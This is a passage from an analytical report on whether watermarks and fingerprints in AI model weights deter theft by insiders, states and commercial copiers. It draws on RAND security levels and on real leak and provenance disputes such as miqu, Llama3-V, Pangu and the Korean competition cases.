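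The government would then need evidence of where the sample had been, such as system logs or an agent's account, but this is the evidence it most wants to keep secret. It could show this evidence privately to allies and ask them to join the accusation. Their support might persuade other governments, but the public would still have to trust the accusation without seeing the most important evidence for it.

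## Do marks on individual copies deter insiders?

Insiders look easier to deter than states because the developer already knows who they are. Only a limited number of employees can access the weights, and a mark on each copy could show whose copy leaked. Most of these employees live where the police and courts can act against them. A state may ignore an indictment, but an engineer would lose a job and probably a career, and might go to prison.

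### Certainty and severity

The inequality for deterrence multiplies the chance of a penalty by its size, so a 50% chance of two years in prison should deter as well as a 5% chance of 20 years. Research on crime suggests that the likelier, shorter sentence deters better. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

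Much of the evidence on certainty of punishment comes from policing. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions across the city, and car thefts on those blocks fell by about three-quarters. The bombing had nothing to do with car theft, so the police presence probably caused the drop. Harsher sentences usually have a smaller effect. In Florida, young offenders faced much heavier penalties from the day they turned 18, but their rate of offending barely changed. California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests among people with two strikes by nearly a fifth, but it did so by threatening them with 25 years to life.

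Most of these studies concern street crime, and nobody has run a comparable one on engineers at AI companies. Nagin also found better evidence for police who prevent crimes by standing guard than for detectives who solve them afterwards. An alarm that goes off during the copying is closer to guarding, while a per-copy mark is closer to detective work. The mark does nothing while an employee copies the file, and it identifies the employee only if the copy turns up, perhaps years later.

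The certainty of being identified may matter especially to well-paid staff, because much of what they would lose doesn't depend on the prison sentence. Suppose someone offers an engineer $2 million for the weights, and the engineer would lose $10 million in future earnings if the employer found out. If the chance of identification is above 20%, the engineer would lose money on average by accepting, even without counting prison. A longer sentence would lower that threshold, but only for engineers who expect a court to impose it.

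### From a leaked copy to its holder

Tracing a leak with a per-copy mark takes five steps:

1. **Issue.** The developer generates an identifier, plants it in a copy of the weights and gives that copy to one person or customer. Planting a mark can take so little time that even a copy that exists for one afternoon could have its own.
2. **Record.** The developer notes who received which identifier, and when. The register has to be somewhere the holders can't edit it.
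3. **Leak.** Somebody takes the copy outside the company. The mark raises no alarm.
4. **Recovery.** The developer gets hold of the leaked weights or, with some schemes, queries a service that runs them.
5. **Match.** The developer reads the identifier and looks it up. If the thief has damaged the mark too much to read it directly, the developer compares what is left with every entry in the register.

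The comparison in the last step needs a much lower error rate than a test of ownership. Suppose a test wrongly matches an innocent holder's entry once in 1,000 comparisons. If the developer compares a damaged mark with the entries of 50 employees, there is about a 5% chance that at least one innocent person will match. With 10,000 customers, a false match is almost certain. Longer identifiers reduce this risk because two long random numbers are less likely to resemble each other by accident.

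### Where the trace breaks

A mark can identify only the person or group the developer issued the copy to. If five researchers work on one copy, a match can't show which of them stole it.

Borrowed credentials are harder to deal with, because they make the evidence point to a specific wrong person. Even RAND's lowest security level forbids staff to share accounts, but a thief can still steal a password, and colleagues sometimes lend each other credentials as a favour. According to the American indictment of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the badge records would have wrongly placed Ding at the building.

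Two holders could also combine their copies. In a mark like Brown and colleagues', each bit of the record is a faint pattern that pushes certain weights one way for a 1 and the opposite way for a 0. Suppose two engineers average their copies, which use the same patterns but carry different random 128-bit records. The pattern survives at full strength wherever the two records have the same bit, but it cancels out where they differ, so the developer reads a 1 or a 0 at random there.

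Two random records differ in about half their bits, so the averaged copy would agree with each engineer's record on about 96 of the 128 bits. It would agree with anyone else's on about 64, with a standard deviation of five to six bits. The decoder could no longer recover either record, but a developer with a complete register could still identify both engineers.

Larger conspiracies would be harder to trace. If ten engineers averaged their copies, the result would agree with each one's record on only about 60% of the bits, and an innocent employee's record would match that well by chance about once in 100 times. *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) presents codes designed to resist this kind of attack. It also proves that no code can completely rule out accusing an innocent person, although a longer one can make it very unlikely. Ten engineers would be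 a large conspiracy, but even two could find the marked layer by comparing their copies, then concentrate their retraining on it.

The simplest way for an insider to avoid a personal mark is to take the master copy, which the developer uses to make all the others. The developer could give the master its own mark, which would at least narrow the suspects to the people who had access to it.

### Better security leaves fewer personal copies

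At SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places where employees can't simply make another copy. Even authorised users would normally work through software that stops them from reading the weights directly, except on an isolated network in a room that storage devices can't enter or leave.

| Kind of access at SL3 | Maximum number of people | What a mark could identify |
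|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on output | 100 | The server's copy, which many people share |
| Direct access on the isolated network | 50 | One person, if each session loads a separately marked copy |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 | One copying operation, which the log connects to the people who requested and approved it |

In one of RAND's examples, the output limit is one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, so one person would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. Compression would shorten this. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size, and extracting a tenth would still take one person more than eight years. A model pieced together this way would carry the server's mark rather than a personal one.

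Measures that prevent leaks can therefore make them harder to trace. If a developer gives every researcher a marked copy, it can trace a leak to one person, but every researcher then has something to leak. Following RAND's advice reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer marks that can be matched to individuals.

The developer can regain some ability to trace leaks by adding a new mark whenever its software opens a session on the isolated network or makes an approved copy. Researchers might object to working with slightly different weights each day, because small differences can complicate experiments. An insider who controls the marking software could also copy the weights before the software marks them.

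Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought weights couldn't be secure unless the developer reduced the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Per-copy marks are more useful to a developer that takes the second view, since more of its staff could leak a copy.

RAND also wants employees to know that the company monitors how they use the weights, "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees". It suggests telling them that the company will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, and asking them to sign a statement about this, which seems to improve compliance. If Nagin's conclusion applies here, the notice about monitoring should deter more than the warning about prosecution.

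A developer could add to the notice that each copy has its own mark, without explaining the method. However, staff who never receive a copy would have little reason to fear the mark. They might worry more about a decoy, which RAND suggests. The company puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that nobody has a reason to access, and an alarm sounds if anyone does. Most employees don't know where the decoys are. Many experts doubt that decoys work, but a decoy can at least expose a thief before they take the real weights.

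### What logs and marks each prove

The notice about monitoring relies mainly on access logs, and the developer needs those with or without marks.

| Question | Access log | Per-copy mark |
|---|---|---|
| When can it raise an alarm? | During the copying | After someone finds the copy |
| Whom does it identify? | The account that opened the weights | The registered holder of the leaked copy |
| Does it show that the weights left the company? | Only if it also covers outgoing transfers | Yes, once someone finds the copy outside |
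| Does it help if the recipient hides the copy? | Yes | No |
| How could an insider defeat it? | Use another person's account, or alter the log | Use another person's copy, or remove the mark |

At every security level, RAND calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, the log should go into a system that lets people add entries but not edit them, and at SL4, the hardware should prevent editing.

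Access logs and marks are most useful together. Suppose a log shows that 30 employees opened the weights in the month before a leak, all for legitimate reasons. The log alone wouldn't identify the leaker, but a mark in the leaked copy could point to one of them. If the mark instead pointed to someone whose account hadn't opened the weights for a year, investigators would have reason to suspect a stolen copy or a mistake in the register.

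How much a mark adds depends on where the weights go. The next table assumes, as in the earlier invented examples, that someone can check a published copy 98% of the time and a state's secret copy 5% of the time. It also assumes that the mark survives 80% of the time and that a surviving mark points to the right person 90% of the time. Investigators can identify the thief from logs 30% of the time, whatever happens to the copy.

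| What the insider does with the weights | Chance of identification by the mark | By the log | By either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes them | 71% | 30% | 79% |
| Gives them to a state that hides them | 4% | 30% | 33% |

The engineer with the $2 million offer would refuse if the chance of identification was above 20%. The mark alone would deter that engineer from publishing the weights, but not from passing them to a foreign intelligence service. The log alone would deter both. The figures for the log and the mark together are somewhat too high because they treat the two as independent, and borrowed credentials could make both point to the wrong person.

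An insider is therefore easier to deter than a state only if the developer has a way to identify the insider.

### A marked copy that leaked anyway

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Mistral blamed the leak on a customer's over-enthusiastic employee. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Nasery and colleagues cite the leak as an example of why developers want fingerprints.

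Mensch did not name the customer or the employee. He also did not say whether each customer's copy had a different watermark, or whether Mistral learned the source of the leak from the watermark, from the customer or from someone else.

Mensch announced no legal action and suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. The file kept circulating, and hobbyists built new models from it. The watermark evidently didn't deter the employee, who may not have known about it. Mistral might have prevented the leak by telling every customer's staff that their copy was traceable, since someone who leaks out of enthusiasm probably has less to gain than someone who sells secrets.

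### Two recent insider cases

Neither of the best-known recent cases involving employees of American AI developers began with stolen weights.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking its documents three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The documents described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and some contained chip blueprints. China Money Network reports that Ding uploaded them between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he also told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

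A mark on Google's weights could not have helped, because Ding took documents rather than weights. A different hidden mark in each employee's copy of the documents might have helped if a marked copy had turned up at a Chinese company. The prosecution relied on the uploads, Ding's downloads to a personal computer and his dealings in China.

The uploads continued for almost a year, although the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google's records may have been good enough to reconstruct the theft later, but they did not stop it at the time. Ding's convictions for trade-secret theft still stand, but Ding was appealing as of October 2026, MLex reports.

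In the second case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room that often hosted discussions of unreleased research and business plans. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that staff allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October.

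In October OpenAI said nobody had taken weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors alleged that the engineer had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A mark on weights would not show up in a recording or a photograph of a document. It could have helped only if the uploads had included weights and investigators had recovered them.

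OpenAI dismissed the engineer on 9 October, the day of the arrest. The charge carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse granted him release on a $1 million bond and ordered him to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that the engineer's lawyer looks forward to defending the case. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

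DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers who commented on the case called for tighter controls on what employees can reach. Those controls would deny access, so they could stop even an employee who didn't care about being identified.

### Whom would certain identification deter?

The effect of a mark depends heavily on why the insider leaks. RAND's list of ways to recruit insiders, which draws on espionage cases from many industries, suggests four kinds of leaker.

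**Money.** An employee who sells secrets wants to stay free and spend the proceeds, so near-certain identification should be a strong deterrent. But a mark wouldn't deter someone who takes money without realising that they are helping a thief. RAND gives the example of a company that pays an engineer to try out a demonstration product, which might really be a way into the developer's network.

An insider who steals weights for ideological reasons may want the public to have them. Publishing the weights makes the mark easy to check, but the leaker may be willing to accept the consequences. Edward Snowden, for example, identified himself within days of the first news stories based on his leaks. Among people who publish weights for a cause, a mark would deter only those who want to remain anonymous. Other ideological insiders serve their cause in secret, like Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside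 American intelligence for well over a decade. If someone like her passed weights to a government that hid them, the mark would probably never identify her.

A mark may not deter a coerced employee, who may consider prison a lesser harm than danger to their family. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. The employee might still use the mark to argue against the theft, since the blackmailer could lose a valuable source if the copy were traced.

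But a mark could also help the blackmailer. RAND describes adversaries who persuade someone to copy a single file, supposedly as a harmless favour, and then threaten to report them unless they do more. If the file contains the employee's mark, the blackmailer has better evidence against them. The developer can weaken this threat by promising leniency to employees who report such an approach early.

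Being identified matters little to an insider if a foreign service gets them abroad first. The allegations in the OpenAI case show what help from a state might look like, even though the judge found no proof of spying. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the engineer had planned to fly to Riyadh with them on a one-way ticket on 12 October, and that the Saudi consulate offered to pay whatever bail the court set.

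The FBI made the arrest three days before that flight and nine days after OpenAI found the first recorder. Investigators who had to wait for stolen weights to surface abroad would rarely be so quick. A foreign service can also train an agent before the agent applies to the developer, and that agent may have accepted the risk of exposure from the start. Logs that trigger an alarm during the copying are more useful than marks against these thieves, because they leave time for an arrest.

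### Accusing the wrong employee

The more confidence a company has in its marks, the more likely it is to treat the holder of a leaked copy as the thief. Suppose, for illustration, that the holder is responsible for 70% of leaks from personal copies, an outsider who took over the holder's account for 20%, and a colleague for 10%. Even if the company reads the mark perfectly, there is a 30% chance that the holder is innocent, and no improvement in the mark would change that.

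Before accusing anyone, the company should look for evidence about the person as well as the copy. It could check whether the account was active while its owner was on a plane, or whether the owner's laptop contained malware. Badge scans and camera footage can also help, preferably together, since a colleague can borrow a badge. The accused employee should be able to have an independent expert repeat the test and inspect the register, because a clerical error in the register would produce a perfect match with the wrong name.

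False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a company punishes 60% of guilty holders and 20% of innocent holders whose copies leak, employees have less to gain by staying honest. A dishonest employee has more reason to steal a colleague's copy, because the colleague may be blamed.

Colleagues are also a valuable source of warnings. RAND cites an American defence study which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff who have seen the company ruin an innocent engineer may be slower to report their next suspicion.

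## What do fingerprints achieve in commercial disputes?

Fingerprinting is more likely to help a model's owner against a commercial copier than against a spy. Training a large model is expensive, so many developers adapt a published one instead. Most of them follow the licence, according to Wang, Ma and colleagues, but some falsely claim to have trained the model from scratch. Xu and colleagues say that copiers commonly make only minimal changes before redistributing a model. A copier benefits from a false claim of originality only if people see the model, so the copier has to put it where others can test it.

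| Step from theft to penalty | Commercial copier | State using the model secretly |
|---|---|---|
| The copy becomes checkable | The company publishes the weights or sells access | Somebody has to defect or break into a closed network |
| The mark survives | Many copiers barely disguise the model | The state can afford months of laundering |
| The match convinces | A civil court asks whether copying is more likely than not | Other governments may have to trust secret evidence |
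| The match points to someone | The company's name is on the product | The holder may not be the thief |
| A costly response follows | The company can lose customers, funding or a lawsuit | A government has to risk retaliation |

Weaker tests can be useful in civil cases because the standard of proof is lower than in criminal ones. On a pessimistic reading of Bin Adil and Aamir's results, a match from their ancestry tool had a likelihood ratio of only about 36. If the developer's claim had a 10% chance of being right before the test, a match would raise that to 80%, which is enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction.

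A few queries may be enough to distinguish a marked model from an unrelated one. Nasery and colleagues found that most unmarked models would give a planted answer less than 10% of the time. At a 10% rate, an unrelated model would give the planted answer to five or more of ten secret questions in only about one of every 600 tests.

A civil court can also order the accused company to hand over its weights and training logs. The fingerprint match then only has to be strong enough to justify the order, and the court can decide the case from the logs.

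If fingerprints mainly settle disputes over licences and credit, the public cases should show them doing so. The evidence so far is mixed.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

At the end of May 2024, three students launched Llama3-V, a model that works with images as well as text. Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg were undergraduates at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery studied at the University of Southern California. Within days, other developers noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

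Anyone could download both models, so outsiders compared the weights directly. *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights* (TomoshibiAkira, 2024) is a short script that confirms that every block of weights in one model has a counterpart with the same name in the other. Matching names might only mean that the two teams had used the same software, so the script also measures the difference between each block and its counterpart. According to BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, the differences followed a bell curve centred near zero. Copying the weights and adding a little random noise would produce that pattern.

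The Tsinghua team also had evidence from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts that its members had scanned and annotated without publishing the data. Team member Liu Zhiyuan said that Llama3-V could read the slips too and made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua model, according to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. The shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than the correct answers, because two independent models could both learn to read a character correctly but would be less likely to misread it in the same way.

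The unpublished data worked much like a planted mark, though the team had apparently not collected it for that purpose. Few developers will have data this distinctive. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) warn in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that this kind of test depends heavily on the questions, since unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended ones.

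Liu said the Llama3-V team deleted its files and promotional posts as suspicion grew. Sharma and Garg then admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to the Chinese model (South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). They said Aljadery had written the code and had not answered their requests for proof of originality (Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*). They apologised for failing to check the work themselves and said they would withdraw the model (TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024).

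The affair lasted less than a week. The students lost the credit they had sought, and the director of Stanford's AI laboratory publicly criticised them. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) describes how Chinese state media later used the incident to disparage American research.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group made the accusation in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which lists six authors but no affiliations.

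They alleged "upcycling", in which a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training. Their test has three steps:

1. In every layer, measure the standard deviation of the numbers in each of the four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output.
2. For each type of matrix, line up the results from the first layer to the last. This gives four curves per model. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter curve to fit.
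3. Calculate the correlation between each curve and its counterpart in the other model.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973. Their average, 0.927, is well above the usual range. The curves also stayed similar in a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, so admitting that it was based on another company's model would also have damaged the lab's case for the chips.

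The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had followed the applicable rules when it used other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

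The statistics have several weaknesses. The test reduces billions of weights to one number per layer for each type of matrix. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so each curve contains less information than its length suggests. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations ranging from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, whose models share training infrastructure and methods. If the shared methods caused the highest scores, Huawei might have scored highly by copying Alibaba's published design and training recipe without copying its weights.

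A later online version of *LLM-Fingerprint* (sweetsky123, 2025) concedes that one or two overlaps could be coincidence but argues that Pangu has too many, including in its biases and normalisation weights. However, a shared recipe that caused one of these overlaps could also have caused the others.

Zhang and Goldstein report that the method classified 99.6% of model pairs correctly on a benchmark of model ancestry. But the benchmark leaves out models that developers have enlarged, which is what HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing to Qwen.

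The original GitHub page disappeared. Somebody uploaded it again and made the new page read-only on 31 July. According to that page, self-described members of Huawei's team sent messages supporting the accusation, but nobody could verify who they were. In February 2026 Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

There was no obvious way to settle the dispute. The accusers did not own Qwen, so they had no standing to ask a court for Huawei's training logs. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a permissive licence that allows modification, so even a proven match would have hurt Huawei's claim to originality more than it hurt Alibaba.

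### Better statistics

Zhang and Goldstein's own test can distinguish copied weights from a copied recipe. Every language model contains a table that represents each word fragment as a list of *n* numbers. The test finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, then the reordering of the *n* columns that comes closest to that rotation. If *c* measures how closely the two agree, the probability of such agreement between unrelated models is at most about

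*p* = *n*! × *e*^(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! allows for the number of possible reorderings. For related models *c* grows in proportion to *n*, so *p* becomes extremely small.

To check that the test ignores shared training data, the researchers trained four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. Only models with the same starting point matched. They also replaced a Qwen model's table with a blank one for a different vocabulary and continued training. The test found no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens, but after 3.3 billion, *p* had fallen to 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. This second experiment is relevant to Pangu because its accusers suspected that Huawei had changed the vocabulary to hide the model's origin.

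A similar approach in *Independence Tests for Language Models* gave extremely small *p*-values for all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. One of the models had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original run.

If a company sells only access to its model, a developer can use its own training records to test whether that model was derived from the developer's. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's behaviour reflects the order of the data used to train the developer's model. For one model with 7 billion weights, 64 million tokens of queries produced a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁰. At the running cost RAND cited in 2024, those queries would cost about $320.

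The same test revealed an apparent labelling error in a version of the Pythia model that researchers commonly use. Its documentation says the training data contained no duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that its makers trained it on the data with duplicates (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰). A very small *p*-value can therefore show that documentation is wrong without showing that anyone lied.

### Two South Korean cases in 2026

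In January 2026, two companies faced accusations of copying in a South Korean government competition that required them to train their models from scratch.

On 1 January Ko Seokhyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, small sets of numbers that rescale the signals inside each layer, and found similarities of up to 96.8%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

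Upstage invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing the next day and showed them its training logs and saved versions of the model. Digital Today reports that about 2,000 more watched online. Upstage's chief executive said that LayerNorm weights in unrelated models are naturally similar. Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim before checking it further.

The mistake was using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Lists of mostly positive numbers always do to some extent. For two unrelated lists with the same mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the cosine similarity is roughly *μ*²/(*μ*² + *σ*²). With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, two unrelated models would score about 0.96.

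Ko's company corrected this in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* by subtracting each list's mean before comparing them.

| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Upstage's model and Zhipu's | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Microsoft's Phi and Zhipu's model (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and Zhipu's model (its known parent) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

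The other accusation concerned Naver Cloud's vision encoder, the part of its model that converts images into numbers. Newsspace (2026) reports that developers compared it with the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen and found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of at least 98.98%. This match therefore passed the check that Ko's had failed. Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

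The government disqualified Naver on 15 January, even though the company had passed the performance tests and the encoders it used were free for anyone to use. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that ten outside experts had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs. Naver accepted the decision and lost the chance of further government resources. SemiAnalysis notes in Naver's defence that the encoders are separate neural networks.

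| Dispute | Evidence of copying | Planted mark? | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V | Similar weights and shared mistakes | No | An admission |
| Pangu | Similar patterns in the weights | No | Nothing so far |
| Upstage | Similar LayerNorm weights | No | Training logs and a better comparison |
| Naver | Nearly identical encoder weights | No | An admission and the competition's rules |

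In these cases, fingerprints were more useful for opening an inquiry than for settling it. The accusers did not need planted marks because both models in each dispute were public and anyone could compare them.

### Models on customers' own machines

Some customers, such as banks and government departments, want to run a model on their own machines to keep confidential data on site, so the vendor has to give them the weights. The vendor knows who holds each copy and can specify the consequences of a leak in the contract. This makes per-copy marks more useful here than in most other settings.

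A vendor with 1,000 customers needs an efficient way to produce 1,000 different fingerprints. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) presents a generator that turns a written description of a fingerprint into the weights that plant it, without retraining the language model each time. The generator worked on new descriptions and did little harm to the model's other abilities.

A contract can make the customer liable for any leak of its copy, whoever caused it. The vendor then has to show only whose copy leaked, not whether an employee or an intruder leaked it. Under such a clause, Mistral could have claimed damages from its customer over the miqu leak without identifying the employee responsible. The contract can also forbid the customer from altering the fingerprint and allow the vendor to inspect the customer's servers.

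Liability for leaks gives customers a reason to protect the weights. Suppose a customer would owe $20 million in damages for a leak traced to it, and the vendor could trace half of all leaks. Better security that cut the risk of a leak from 10% to 2% a year would save the customer an average of $800,000 a year in damages. If the customer knew that nobody could trace its copy, it would save nothing. Fingerprinting can therefore help keep out spies who don't care about being identified, by encouraging customers to pay for stronger defences.

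A customer could reply that the vendor leaked the copy, since the vendor made it and may have kept a duplicate. The vendor can rebut this claim more easily if an outside party plants the mark and the vendor never holds the finished copy. Courts may refuse to enforce agreed damages that are far higher than any plausible loss.

### When a state-linked company sells the stolen model

If a company with ties to a foreign government sells a product built on stolen weights, the developer can test the product's model for a fingerprint as easily as it could test a licence breaker's. The developer can then sue the company without proving who broke into its network or whether the government ordered the theft. If the developer never licensed or published the weights, the company can't claim that it had permission to use them.

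But the original would still be secret, so outsiders could not compare two public models as they did in the four disputes. A planted mark with a published key would therefore be more useful here than in those cases.

The penalty may also be smaller for a state-linked company. In the earlier invented example, a 50% chance of a penalty of 400 deterred a firm that would have gained 50 from using a stolen model openly. If a state-linked company kept four-fifths of its sales and assets where foreign courts could not reach them, the penalty might be only 80. The company would then expect to lose 40, less than the 50 it would gain, even though the fingerprint worked just as well. To deter the company, the developer would need it to depend more on customers or suppliers in countries willing to act on the match.

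## Should fingerprinting count toward a security level?

A fingerprint can be useful in a commercial dispute even though it did nothing to stop the copying. But a RAND security level measures whether a developer can stop a given class of attacker from taking the weights, and a fingerprint can only affect who tries to take them and what the developer does afterwards.

Suppose five groups a year would attempt a theft, each with a 20% chance of success, so the developer can expect an average of one theft a year. If fingerprinting deters two of the groups, the average falls to 0.6. Better security that cuts each group's chance to 12% would lower the average by the same amount. But a government concerned about whether a determined spy agency would succeed needs the better security, because the three groups that fingerprinting doesn't deter still have a 20% chance.

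### What RAND's benchmarks include

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system with the measures it considers the minimum for stopping the class of attacker that level addresses. These measures include encryption, limits on access, monitoring, staff vetting, isolation and tests by outside hackers. No level includes marking the weights, either in the summary tables or in the detailed descriptions in Appendix B.

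RAND studied only how to prevent theft. It left out planning for the harm afterward, though it called such planning important, so the omission of marking doesn't mean RAND rejected it. RAND also describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a developer can depart from the lists if it reaches the same goal another way.

Several measures on the lists do more to discover or discourage theft than to block it.

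| Measure | Level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the company's network for copies of the weights that break the rules | SL2 | Finds stray copies before a thief does |
| Reporting severe or suspected breaches to the police and others affected | SL2 | Brings in outside help |
| Placing decoy weights, or "honeypots" | SL3 | Raises an alarm when an intruder opens them |
| Telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights | SL3 | Discourages theft |
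| Running software that tries to send itself out of the protected servers | SL4 | Reveals gaps in the isolation |
| Testing employees' integrity occasionally | SL4 | Discourages misconduct |

Decoys are the closest comparison to fingerprinting. RAND includes them at SL3 despite many experts' doubts, and asks for high-quality, heavily monitored ones at SL4, so doubts about a measure don't rule it out. But RAND includes decoys because an early alarm may let the developer respond before the harm becomes irreversible. A fingerprint in a stolen copy can be read only after the thief has the weights.

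RAND is also cautious about defences specific to AI, such as adding a private prefix to users' prompts or a little noise to the model's answers. It considers these less reliable than most of its other measures and expects advice about them to change quickly. It left out two techniques, model pruning and network distillation, because it found little evidence that they worked. It might well have left out fingerprinting in 2024 for the same reason.

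### Later standards and company commitments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already includes a general control that resembles marking, called "tainting", in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting* reproduces it. An organisation embeds data or capabilities in its systems to find out whether anyone has removed information. For example, it can add false names and email addresses to a customer database. If a message arrives at one of those addresses, somebody has probably taken the data.

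A planted mark applies the same idea to weights, but the developer has to find the stolen copy and test it, whereas a false address alerts its owner when a thief uses it. NIST's control also appears to be optional, since UpGuard's *SI-20*, a guide from a security vendor, lists no standard baseline that requires it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed attempt to turn RAND's highest level into a standard, builds on the same catalogue. It specifies 43 controls, none of which is tainting. However, this preliminary draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. A developer can mark its weights in an afternoon, so this version would not be expected to include marking.

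In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose to stop theft by isolating the systems that hold the weights in "Weight Enclaves" and using hardware to limit how much data can leave each one. They want this limit to hold even if an intruder gets past every other defence unnoticed. They would allow larger transfers only on encrypted physical media.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems, does not mention marking in its advice on the weights of deployed models either. RAND's fuller list has 19 controls for these weights, including backups, network restrictions and regular vulnerability scans. It recommends hashes to detect changes to the developer's own copy. A hash can't serve as a fingerprint, because a thief can change it by altering a single weight.

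The leading companies' commitments give RAND's levels practical importance:

- **Google DeepMind** published version 3.1 of its Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. For misuse risks it sets a "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. The 2025 version reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports.
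- **Anthropic** once promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a RAND security level as an example.
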